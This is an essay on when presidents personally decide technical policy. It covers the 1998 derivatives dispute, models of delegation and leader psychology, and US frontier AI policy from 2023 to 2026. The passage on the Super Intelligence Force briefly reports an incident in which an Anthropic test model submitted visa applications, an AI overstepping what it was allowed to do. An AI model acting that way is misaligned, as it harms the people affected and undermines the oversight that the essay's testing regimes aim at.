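The dispute over derivatives was as technical as any of these and arguably as important, but it never became Clinton's decision. An over-the-counter derivative is a contract made directly between two parties rather than on an exchange, and its value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. By the end of 1998, outstanding contracts worldwide had a face value of about $80 trillion. The amounts at risk were far smaller, but few people outside the large banks knew by how much.

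In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small independent agency that Brooksley Born chaired, published a paper asking whether this market needed new rules. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, objected publicly the same day. They argued that merely raising the question could cast doubt on whether existing contracts were enforceable. They then asked Congress to stop her, and in October it barred her commission from issuing new rules for about six months.

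All four officials sat on the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, but the president took no visible part. Clinton seems to have been at step 0 or 1 on Born's proposal. He signed the spending act that contained the temporary ban, which is formally step 2, but a president can sign such an act without knowing about a clause like that. In December 2000 he also signed a law that exempted most of the market from regulation, again as part of a large spending package. He said in a 2010 interview that he had been wrong to take advice against regulating derivatives, so someone briefed him at some point, though not necessarily in 1998 or with a choice of options.

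Complexity doesn't explain the president's absence well, because officials could have put the dispute to him in one line, as a choice between letting Born's commission consider new rules and stopping it. Congress decided more or less that question.

A better explanation is that the senior officials weren't deadlocked. Three powerful agency heads agreed and opposed a fourth, Born, who had no ally in the cabinet. The EPA was also a single agency facing sceptical departments in 1987, but the secretary of state supported it and could take the matter to Reagan. Born's opponents had no reason to ask Clinton for a ruling when Congress would give them one. Because her commission was independent, it was also harder for Clinton to instruct her, so taking the dispute to him was less useful to either side.

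A shock came in September 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with an enormous portfolio of derivatives, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded fourteen financial firms to put in about $3.6 billion, and the immediate danger passed. Congress still imposed the ban on new rules the following month. Clinton may have had less attention to spare because he was facing the start of an impeachment inquiry, and the rescue meant that nobody needed a decision from him.

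### Which routes recur

The table sets the six routes against the four cases.

| Route | Hydrogen bomb | Ozone | Stem cells | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Yes | Yes, probably the main route | No clear sign | No, three agencies against one |
| Shock | Yes, the Soviet test | Little sign in 1987 | No | Yes, but it did not reach Clinton as a choice |
| Conflict over morals or costs | Yes | Yes, deaths against industry's costs | Yes, the main route | Yes, but officials argued mostly about legal certainty |
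| Legal need for consent | Yes | No, though a court deadline on the EPA added pressure | No | Only for the acts of Congress |
| Summit | No | No, diplomats negotiated | No | No |
| Outsiders with direct access | Yes, Senator McMahon | Little sign | Yes | Not to Clinton, as far as is known |

All three cases that reached a president involved a conflict that expertise could not settle. Two also involved deadlock, and in both an official deliberately took the dispute upward. Lilienthal's commission wrote to Truman, and Shultz told Meese that he was ready to go to Reagan. Law and shock influenced the timing of decisions more than the choices themselves. Summit diplomacy played no part in these cases, so they cannot be used to judge how often it matters.

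In all three cases, officials had also reduced a very technical subject to a short list before the president decided. Truman had one recommendation to accept or refuse, Bush had three main options, and Reagan had no more than three on any question. As the simplified model of delegation suggests, a complex matter can still reach a president once officials can reduce it to a few options. The derivatives dispute suggests that somebody with access to the president also has to want his answer.

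Whoever reduces a question in this way gains power. Truman's advisers separated testing the bomb from building it, which made it easier to say yes. Bush's third option relied on an estimate of how many cell lines existed. Reagan saw a dispute over voting rules in which the default could decide the size of the cut. The president still makes a real choice, but only among the options that reach him, and he has to take the facts on trust.

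Four cases are too few to show how often any route leads to the president, and three of them were chosen because they reached him. Deadlocks and moral conflicts may be just as common among technical matters that never escalate. The derivatives case is one such matter, but it differs from the other three in several ways, including the agency's independence and the rescue by private firms, so the comparison can't show why Clinton stayed out. For a proper test, a researcher could list every interagency disagreement in the Domestic Policy Council's files for a few years, record how technical each one was and how much coverage it had received beforehand, and only then check which ones reached Reagan.

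## When personal involvement makes a leader's psychology matter

A leader's psychology can explain a policy choice only if the leader personally made the choice and a different leader would have chosen differently. Reagan met the first condition on the ozone treaty, where he chose between options on five disputed points, but another president with the same memo might have initialled the same options.

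Greenstein's *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967) draws a similar distinction. An action is indispensable if events would have gone differently without it, and an actor is indispensable if somebody else in the same position would have acted differently. Strictly, he adds, the actor's personal characteristics, rather than the actor, may be dispensable. As a rough test, he suggests imagining how other available people would have behaved in comparable circumstances. For the ozone memo, that means asking what George H. W. Bush, then vice president, or Walter Mondale, who had lost the 1984 election, would have done.

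Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, compares two decisions by George W. Bush. He thinks one could argue that any president would have attacked al-Qaeda in Afghanistan after 11 September 2001. But he finds it much less likely that another president, particularly Al Gore, would have invaded Iraq, though nobody can check what Gore would have done. Bush invaded despite serious reservations from his secretary of state, many army officers and American allies, and few people had foreseen the invasion a year earlier. He was at step 3 or 4 on the scale of involvement both times, yet his own beliefs probably mattered much more in the decision on Iraq.

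Other political scientists give the individual less weight. Pfiffner says that Terry Moe and others treat presidents as generic people who respond to the incentives of the office.

### Conditions for individual influence

Greenstein argued that one person's actions affect events most when the situation is open to change and the person is well placed and skilled enough to change it. Openness is hard to measure, and Greenstein warned that it would be circular to call a situation open just because one person managed to change it.

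People's behaviour varies more with their personal characteristics when a situation is ambiguous, and less when they expect punishment for choosing the wrong option. Greenstein also cites work by Robert Lane and David Sears on when opinions are likely to be irrational, for example when an issue is remote or the consequences of acting are hard to assess. He thinks personal differences in general have more effect under the same conditions.

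A policy is technically complex when its consequences are difficult to assess. Complexity may therefore make leaders less likely to decide a matter themselves, but give their beliefs and temperament more influence when they do.

Margaret Hermann lists similar conditions for foreign policy, according to American Foreign Relations' *Decision Making Survey of fpa theoretical approaches*. She expects a leader's characteristics to matter more when the leader has wide latitude or no diplomatic training, and when the situation is unusual, ambiguous or very high in stakes. The high-stakes condition is in tension with Greenstein's point about punishment, because voters are more likely to punish a leader for a high-stakes mistake.

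### Predominant leaders

*Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How* (Hermann and Hermann, 1989) distinguishes three types of "ultimate decision unit" in foreign policy. The ultimate decision unit is whoever can commit the government's resources without others readily reversing the decision.

| Decision unit | Who decides | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Predominant leader | One person, whatever the others think | A president who makes policy while answering an unexpected question at a press conference |
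| Single group | The members of one body, together | The Joint Chiefs of Staff on a military issue |
| Multiple autonomous actors | Separate people or bodies, none of which can act alone | The president, his executive branch associates and the Senate on a treaty |

If a senior official or body approves a lower unit's decision without seriously reviewing it, Hermann and Hermann count the lower unit as the decision maker. Their rule matches the five-step scale's distinction between signing and choosing.

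A leader who has the power to decide alone doesn't always use it. To judge whether he does, Hermann and Hermann ask whether he takes a general interest in foreign policy, whether the problem is critical or involves high-level diplomacy, and whether the subject interests him personally. They also ask whether he stays involved after setting the general direction and whether he gives anyone else a veto. None of these questions is about public attention, so if their list is right, a leader can take up an obscure matter simply because it interests him.

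Even a predominant leader's personality may be a poor guide to policy. Hermann and Hermann distinguish leaders who fit new information to firm beliefs, such as Fidel Castro, from leaders who seek other views and adapt to them, such as King Hussein of Jordan. Castro's beliefs were a good guide to what Cuba would do, but predicting Jordan's policy also required knowing what other people were telling Hussein.

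Hermann and Hermann tested this on 5,185 foreign policy events between 1959 and 1968 in 25 countries, not including the United States. Specialists on each country answered questions about its government, and the researchers used the answers to estimate who decided each kind of issue. They used press interviews to measure leaders' openness to information, based on how many distinctions a leader drew when describing people, policies and ideas.

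As Hermann and Hermann had predicted, the less open leaders made more extreme commitments and relied more on economic and military means, but the differences were tiny. On a measure of commitment from 1 (moderate) to 2 (extreme), the less open leaders averaged 1.60, against 1.59 for all predominant leaders. Hermann and Hermann report the differences as statistically significant, but that probably overstates the evidence, because the 3,256 events they attributed to predominant leaders came from little more than twenty people, and one leader's decisions are not independent of each other.

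The study also measured openness only for predominant leaders, so it can't show whether a leader's traits matter more when he decides than when he delegates. *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* (Hermann 2001) describes 65 later case studies, 26 of which involved predominant leaders. Because the project included cases to illustrate each type, that proportion doesn't show how often leaders decide alone.

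### Krasner's reply to the bureaucratic-politics school

By the early 1970s, many scholars thought that presidents had limited control even over major decisions. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison explained policy largely by agencies' routines and by bargaining among officials. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Krasner replied that agencies can make policy independently only when the president isn't paying attention, and that his values determine what he pays attention to. The president also appoints the heads of agencies, decides whose advice he hears and can demand more options.

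Kennedy and his advisers considered six responses to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy rejected the two non-military ones, doing nothing and applying diplomatic pressure, at the start. Allison argued that the office left him no choice, because inaction would have hurt his party in the coming election and destroyed his reputation in Congress. Kennedy himself said he feared impeachment. Krasner called the rejection of the non-military options the most important decision of the crisis and insisted that another president could have chosen differently. His main evidence is that Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles he knew did not dramatically alter the strategic balance.

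A later episode is better evidence of Kennedy's own influence. On 27 October a missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba, and his committee of advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site in response. Kennedy overruled them. By Greenstein's test, he looks hard to replace, because advisers with much the same information had chosen differently. Still, they might have been more cautious if the final responsibility had been theirs.

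Krasner concedes that officials had some influence. The Air Force had wrongly classed the missiles as mobile, so a limited air strike looked unreliable the week Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Krasner accepts that a president short of time may have to take such advice as it stands. He finds Allison more convincing on how officials carried out the policy. Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500, and Allison's evidence suggests that the ships did not move promptly.

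Krasner's argument is hard to disprove, because he can explain any agency's victory by saying that the president wasn't paying attention. Testing it would require measuring attention separately, for example from diaries, before looking at who won. If he is right, a comparison limited to matters that presidents decided would miss part of psychology's effect, because a president's values also determine which matters he takes up.

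### Confidence, trust, curiosity and risk

In the simplified model of delegation, a leader can delegate a decision, guess, or learn more before deciding. He can misjudge what he would lose by doing any of these, and his temperament may affect how he misjudges it.

In the model's complex matter, the agency's bias *b* is 1, the uncertainty σ² is 4 and learning costs 10. An overconfident leader believes, say, that σ² is only 0.25. When attention *s* is 2, he expects to lose 0.5 by deciding without expertise and 2 by delegating, so he decides without expertise and actually loses 8. When *s* is 20, he expects to lose 5 by deciding without expertise, 10 by learning first and 20 by delegating. He again decides without expertise, and loses 80. The table compares him with leaders of other temperaments.

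| Leader | Little attention (*s* = 2) | Much attention (*s* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges everything correctly | Delegates, loses 2 | Learns and decides, loses 10 |
| Overconfident (thinks σ² is 0.25) | Decides without expertise, loses 8 | Decides without expertise, loses 80 |
| Distrustful (thinks *b* is 3) | Decides without expertise, loses 8 | Learns and decides, loses 10 |
| Too trusting (thinks *b* is 0) | Delegates, loses 2 | Delegates, loses 20 |
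| Curious (finds that learning costs him only 1) | Learns and decides, loses 1 | Learns and decides, loses 1 |

Overconfidence adds 6 to the leader's loss when few people are watching and 70 when many are. It also changes which matters he decides himself. He never delegates this matter, however little attention it gets, because he thinks his own guess is more accurate than the agency's decision. But if *s* rises above 40, he expects to lose more than 10 by guessing, so he learns the subject first. Very heavy attention can therefore correct an overconfident leader, provided he sees how much is at stake.

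Distrust harms a leader on the obscure matter, because he overrules officials who would have served him well. It does no harm on the prominent matter, where he would have been right to learn the subject anyway. The reverse is true of too much trust, which keeps him out of the prominent matter, where he loses 10 as a result. Clinton's later regret about derivatives may be an example. In such a case the leader's psychology matters a great deal although he is barely involved, which is evidence against a simple link between how involved a leader is and how much his psychology matters.

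The curious leader does best in the table, but only because the table leaves out his other duties. Learning about bank capital gives him less time for them, even if he enjoys it.

Appetite for risk affects how a leader weighs a large mistake against a small one. Suppose that guessing on the complex matter gives a perfect result three times in four and misses by four units otherwise. The variance is still 4. Because the model squares losses, guessing is four times as bad as delegating, which always misses by one unit. A leader who dislikes errors only in proportion to their size is indifferent between the two, since guessing also misses by one unit on average. A leader who minds a large error hardly more than a small one would rather guess.

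Two decisions on Vietnam suggest that such differences are real. Eisenhower decided against sending ground troops in 1954, and Johnson escalated the war in 1965. According to Pfiffner's summary of a study by John Burke and others, Eisenhower had his advisers argue in front of him, while Johnson tended to discourage debate and narrow his own options. In the model's terms, Eisenhower did more to learn before deciding. But the situation in Vietnam had changed a lot in eleven years, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the decisions came from the two men.

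### Public opinion as a constraint

Heavy public attention also gives a leader less freedom to follow his own preferences. If voters are watching closely and know what they want, almost any leader who hopes to stay in office will give it to them. Leaders may therefore have the most discretion on matters that they care about but the public ignores. This is a serious objection to the claim that a leader's psychology matters more when he is more involved, since public attention is supposed to be one of the main reasons he gets involved.

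A small change to the model makes the objection precise. Let zero now be the result that the public wants and θ the result that the leader wants. If the actual result is *x*, he loses *s*·*x*² for disappointing the public and *v*·(*x* − θ)² for disappointing himself, where *v* is how much he cares about the matter. His best choice is

*x* = *v*θ / (*s* + *v*).

Two possible leaders who want opposite things, one with θ = 1 and the other with θ = −1, would choose policies that differ by 2*v*/(*s* + *v*).

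| Public attention (*s*) | Leader's own concern (*v*) | Difference between the two leaders' policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

The two leaders behave more alike as public attention grows and less alike as their personal concern grows. Personal concern also gives a leader a reason to take over a matter that few people are following. The effect of his psychology therefore depends on why he is involved. His own preferences should show clearly if he took up the matter because he cares about it, but may hardly show if voters forced it on him.

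Kennedy's choices in the missile crisis partly fit the objection. The public did not yet know about the missiles when he ruled out the non-military options, but according to Allison, he was already worried about how voters and Congress would react. The public reaction a leader expects can constrain him before the public knows about an issue.

How tightly voters constrain a leader depends on the circumstances. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001), in *Leadership and Pandering*, model a president who knows more than voters about which policy will work. He may choose a popular policy that he believes is wrong if his choice could swing the election and voters are unlikely to see the results before they vote.

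A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose the president knows that the unpopular option is right. If voters don't see the results before the election, he has a 40 per cent chance of winning with the unpopular option and a 55 per cent chance with the popular one. If they do see them, his chances are 70 and 30 per cent respectively. He therefore does better with the popular option when the results have a 10 per cent chance of appearing before the election (52.5 per cent to 43), and with the unpopular option when they have a 60 per cent chance (58 per cent to 40).

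Canes-Wrone and Shotts (2004), in *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, compared presidents' budget proposals with what the public wanted to spend. Presidents followed opinion more closely on issues that people know from everyday life. As an election approached, presidents of middling popularity were more likely to follow opinion than very popular or very unpopular ones.

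The objection is therefore strongest for familiar issues. On a technical matter, the public may care intensely about the result but have no opinion about how to achieve it. After a reactor accident, voters want safe power stations, but few have a view on cooling systems. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi found that a president's popularity helps him in Congress only on issues that are both salient and complex. They reason that citizens without settled opinions are more willing to follow a president they like. Leaders can also change public opinion. In Pfiffner's account, Bush persuaded Congress and much of the public that war with Iraq was necessary.

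Public attention also reduces differences in leaders' aims much more than differences in their judgement. In the model, the overconfident leader wants the same result as everyone else but still does far worse than a leader who learns first. On salient, complex issues, we should therefore expect leaders to differ more in whom they believe and how sure they are of themselves than in what they are trying to achieve.

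### Deaths in office

Comparing policy before and after a change of leader can give a misleading measure of a leader's influence, because leaders usually change for a reason, and that reason may also affect what happens next. In the lecture slides *Leaders*, Olken gives the example of American presidents, who are more likely to lose elections when the economy is doing badly. If the economy then recovers by itself, the new president will look better than he is.

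Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided much of this problem by studying national leaders who died in office, since the timing of a heart attack has little to do with the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they found 77 such leaders since the Second World War, 57 of them from countries with enough economic data. They excluded another 28 leaders who were assassinated, because political and economic conditions often contribute to assassinations. They then compared economic growth over periods of three to seven years before and after each death.

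Jones and Olken tested whether growth shifts by more than usual, in either direction, after a leader dies. A simple average of the changes would have been misleading. If growth falls by two points after a good leader dies and rises by two points after a bad one dies, the average change is zero, although both leaders mattered. The study found robust evidence of larger shifts, and the effects were strongest in autocracies where the leader faced few constraints. Leaders also appeared to affect policy, particularly monetary policy.

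This is good evidence that individual leaders can matter, and the result for autocracies fits Margaret Hermann's condition that leaders have wide latitude. It is weaker evidence about psychology, because a new leader may also bring a different party, ministers and supporters, any of which could change growth. The study also compares countries rather than policies, so it doesn't show whether leaders had more effect on the policies they decided personally.

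Easterly and Pennings cast some doubt on the idea that leaders matter more in autocracies than in democracies. When they estimated the effects of individual leaders on growth, leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely to have a statistically significant effect. This does not directly contradict Jones and Olken, who tested whether leaders' deaths affected growth across many countries. If growth is more erratic in autocracies, a leader's effect there would need to be larger to be statistically detectable. Still, the mixed evidence is a reason not to rely heavily on the idea that leaders matter more when they face fewer constraints.

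### The selection problem

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a leader's traits affect policy more on the matters he decides than on those he delegates. A simple comparison would not be enough, because crises, new problems and bitter disputes are more likely to reach the leader, and policy on them is also more likely to change regardless of who is in charge.

Suppose a government has 100 contested matters and 100 routine ones. The leader decides 80 of the contested matters and 20 of the routine ones, and officials decide the rest. A new leader arrives, and policy changes on 40 per cent of contested matters and 10 per cent of routine ones, regardless of who decides them. Policy therefore changes on 34 of the 100 matters the leader decides and 16 of the 100 that officials decide. Personal involvement seems to more than double the effect of changing the leader, but the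 whole difference arises because leaders decide more of the contested matters.

Comparing contested matters only with each other would remove the illusion here, since policy changed on 40 per cent of them in both groups. Separating the effects is much harder with real cases, because Margaret Hermann's conditions include ambiguity and high stakes, which give personality more influence but also help to bring a matter to the leader. A researcher would need matters that were equally ambiguous and important but reached different levels by accident, for example because a war took up the leader's time.

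American presidents who died in office offer a few useful comparisons. When Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, he kept most of the cabinet and inherited the same unfinished business, so the same officials continued to handle many delegated matters. Civil rights was one of the matters in which Kennedy was most involved, and Johnson continued his policy. He pressed Congress to pass the bill Kennedy had strengthened, and may have been better than Kennedy at getting it through.

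## Who decided United States rules for frontier AI models, 2023–2026

Between October 2023 and June 2026, two presidents signed orders on frontier AI models, and both left the testing to specialists. The orders show little about how much either president decided himself. Journalists have since reported part of this, mostly citing anonymous officials, so several grades on the five-step scale are provisional.

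### Biden's order and the testing institute

Joe Biden signed the first major order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It also directed the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for such tests. Days later, Commerce announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute early access to their models.

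Biden signed the order containing the 10²⁶ figure, but he probably didn't choose the figure himself. The order also let the Commerce Department replace it, so specialists kept control of the figure formally as well as in practice. Step 2 is the safest grade for the testing rules. Biden may have been at step 3 or 4 on whether to issue an order at all, but the order's text is not enough to establish that.

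Republicans objected that the order would slow American companies, and Donald Trump promised during his campaign to cancel it. He did so on his first day back in office (Gulf News, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). It was one of 78 Biden actions that he revoked in a single document, which would normally be a reason to doubt that he had thought about it, but his campaign promise makes step 4 more likely. The decision needed almost no technical knowledge, because he didn't have to say what should replace the reporting rule. Three days later he signed his own AI order, which directed his advisers to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

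Trump's revocation ended the duty to report but not the institute, which depended on Commerce's decision and on voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security risks and on helping American companies compete. Lutnick announced the change himself, which suggests step 0 or 1 for Trump. The office continued to test models under its new name.

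### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. The order's main advocate was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Governors of both parties objected. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

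The Justice Department carried out its part, starting with an AI task force that Attorney General Pam Bondi announced on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to another law firm, Pillsbury (2026). States kept legislating anyway, and New York and California have passed laws on frontier models.

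Trump's preference was public well before he signed. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* quotes him at an event in July 2025 saying that "foolish rules and even stupid rules" must not hold AI back, and he had also called for a single federal standard. Step 3 or 4 is therefore plausible for the decision to challenge the states. He was probably at step 0 or 1 on which state laws to challenge, because government lawyers made those choices. To grade his role more firmly, we would need to know what he heard and said in the Oval Office before he signed, which neither the order's text nor the later lawsuits can show.

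### Mythos and the May draft

The administration's interest in testing revived because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. Anthropic says Mythos can exploit weaknesses in software at an unprecedented pace. The company gave access to a small consortium of companies through Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model publicly, according to Gold and Holmes's CNN report, *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

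Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that attacks using AI could severely disrupt the banking system, unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal (article carried by Mint as *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*). A White House team spent months negotiating more oversight and consulted a range of industry executives. The proposal for more oversight therefore came from officials worried about a particular danger, and there is no sign that Trump asked for it.

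Under the draft order, the National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified evaluations of frontier models, and the Treasury would set up a way for AI companies to share information with people defending critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. NIST and the government's cybersecurity offices would help define which models counted as frontier models. A former official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop anonymously that earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" from AI companies, but that agencies now felt able to examine models themselves.

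The companies argued mostly about how long the government would have with a model before its public release. Gold and Holmes, citing unnamed sources, report that one version of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some companies wanted about 14. According to Engadget, an earlier version would have required companies to take part, but officials later made participation voluntary. Fortune noted that at least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system.

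NIST had already started without the order, announcing earlier in May that major technology companies would share unreleased models with the government for evaluation. By 21 May the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website. Gold and Holmes don't say who removed it or why. The removal may have been a correction, or someone senior may have wanted NIST to wait for the president. If the second explanation is right, even voluntary testing that an agency had arranged itself depended on White House timing.

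### The cancelled signing of 21 May

The White House had postponed the ceremony several times before settling on Thursday 21 May. It had sent invitations, and some executives were already on their way to Washington, when Trump told reporters he wouldn't sign. He thought the order "gets in the way" and could have been "a blocker".

Press accounts agree that Sacks played a part but disagree about who else did. Sacks had left his government post in late March. According to the AFP story in Gulf News, officials believed he supported the order, but the night before the ceremony he began to warn that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory. Politico and others reported that he called Trump on Thursday morning, which surprised White House staff.

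The Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, said that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also helped persuade Trump. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the Post's story false and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta also disputed the story.

A detail in the Post's own reporting, cited in enikos.gr's Greek summary *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, partly supports Musk. One of the Post's sources said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place later on Thursday afternoon, probably after Trump had told reporters of his decision. But the same source said Trump told his staff only after those calls that the order could not go ahead. He may have decided on a delay in the morning and hardened his position in the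 afternoon.

The evidence about Sacks is better. The Journal reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. Several news organizations describe the same call, though they may all have spoken to the same few officials. Those officials had just lost months of work, and they may have found it easier to blame an outsider than to admit that Trump had never liked the policy. One of Axios' sources gave that explanation, saying that Trump "just hates regulation". Both explanations could be true, since a trusted friend could more easily have persuaded Trump if he already had doubts about the policy.

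The cancellation is at step 4 whichever account is right, because only Trump's reasons and the order of the calls depend on unnamed sources.

Trump could stop the tests without understanding them. He only had to decide whether the government should see models before their release, and one telephone call was enough for him to form an opinion on that. Alexander Sachs used the same kind of access in 1939 to warn Roosevelt about a technical danger, while in 2026 an outsider used it to stop a policy that the government's own specialists had prepared.

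### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised order in private, without the usual livestream, according to The Next Web. Wiles and Bessent had urged him to accept a slimmer version, according to unnamed sources in the same Journal article, which Hindustan Times also ran as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

The review works as follows, according to the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

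1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. **Access.** A developer may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
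4. **Partners.** The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The process is entirely voluntary. The order provides that this part of it may not be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or permit to release a model.

BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the May draft with the signed order and found two notable differences. The maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the consultation now goes through the secretary of commerce instead of directly to the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

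The review period may also have been cut by less than it appears. News reports in May described 90 days before *public* release, whereas the 30 days in the signed order end when the model is released to trusted partners. If a developer gives its partners a model 45 days before the public gets it, the government could have it up to 75 days before public release, compared with 90 under the reported draft. If the partners get it only a week before the public, the government has up to 37 days. The amount of review time lost through Trump's refusal therefore depends on a schedule that the companies control.

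The second change, from the NIST director to the commerce secretary, formally puts a cabinet member between the White House and NIST. It may make little practical difference, because the secretary could already overrule NIST. No published account explains who wanted the change.

Trump seems to have been at step 2 on most of the June text, which others had written and which he had already refused once. The shorter review period is harder to grade. His refusal led to it, but he does not name thirty days in any of these accounts, and officials may have guessed what he would accept. If he demanded a shorter period, he was at step 4. If Wiles and Bessent brought him a finished compromise, he was at step 2, although he greatly influenced it.

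Many of the important choices came after he signed. The agencies had until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and until 1 August to develop the benchmark and design the voluntary framework. Companies were soon unsure what the policy was. By late June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described some in the industry as wishing for regulation like Biden's. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, quoted in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". That is one critic's view, but a voluntary system is likely to work badly if companies think the government has favourites.

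### The stalled plan for an industry regulator

Over the summer, senior officials met almost daily to discuss possible guardrails. One result was a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, a body that supervises the companies that fund it, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority supervises American stockbrokers. Two unnamed people who had seen the draft described it to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

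According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the plan stalled after Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke to Trump. The sequence resembles the one in May, but the evidence that Trump made the decision himself is weaker. He didn't cancel anything in public, and the conversations may not have been the reason the plan stalled. Officials may have been divided, or may have dropped the idea because they expected him to refuse.

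The president may have been anywhere from step 1 to step 4 here. If he told his staff to drop the plan, he made the decision personally. If he heard the complaints and did nothing, he was at step 1, but the result was the same because an executive order needs his signature, whereas an agency can settle matters within its power without him. Ignoring a draft order therefore helps whoever prefers the existing rules, and in 2026 those were the executives who opposed a new regulator.

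### The accord and the new name

On 29 September Trump instead signed an agreement with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump calls it "morally binding".

The accord depends on companies policing themselves. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and other officials believe outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. Presumably they mean that a company could face lawsuits or penalties if it misled investors about its safety controls. But securities law mainly protects investors. It would give little help to a hospital if a model damaged its computers and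 the company had described its controls honestly.

Trump's signature puts him at least at step 2. He may belong higher, since a voluntary accord is close to what he had wanted since May. But the signatures don't show whether he chose an accord over a regulator or accepted what his staff had negotiated.

On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field, so the new usage blurs a distinction that matters to specialists. A name is one of the few parts of AI policy that a president can change without technical advice. Trump probably made this decision himself, at step 4, but the evidence is circumstantial, and an aide could have suggested the phrase.

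Officials adopted the term "SI" quickly, since changing a word takes an agency almost no effort. A Justice Department memo of 13 October, two weeks after the order, uses the term throughout. By contrast, in the research on executive orders, about a third of the specific requests for new rules got no response.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on Sunday 4 October, after meeting AI executives the previous week, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force would consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others.

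The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, would build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. The Force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

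Its leaders did warn companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. They knew of an incident in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Anyone can understand an unwanted visa application, but only specialists can find out why a model submitted one and whether it could do something worse.

The Force brings together people who disagree about oversight. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Michael got the job of building the reporting system, and his scepticism could make the system more acceptable to companies or make it weaker.

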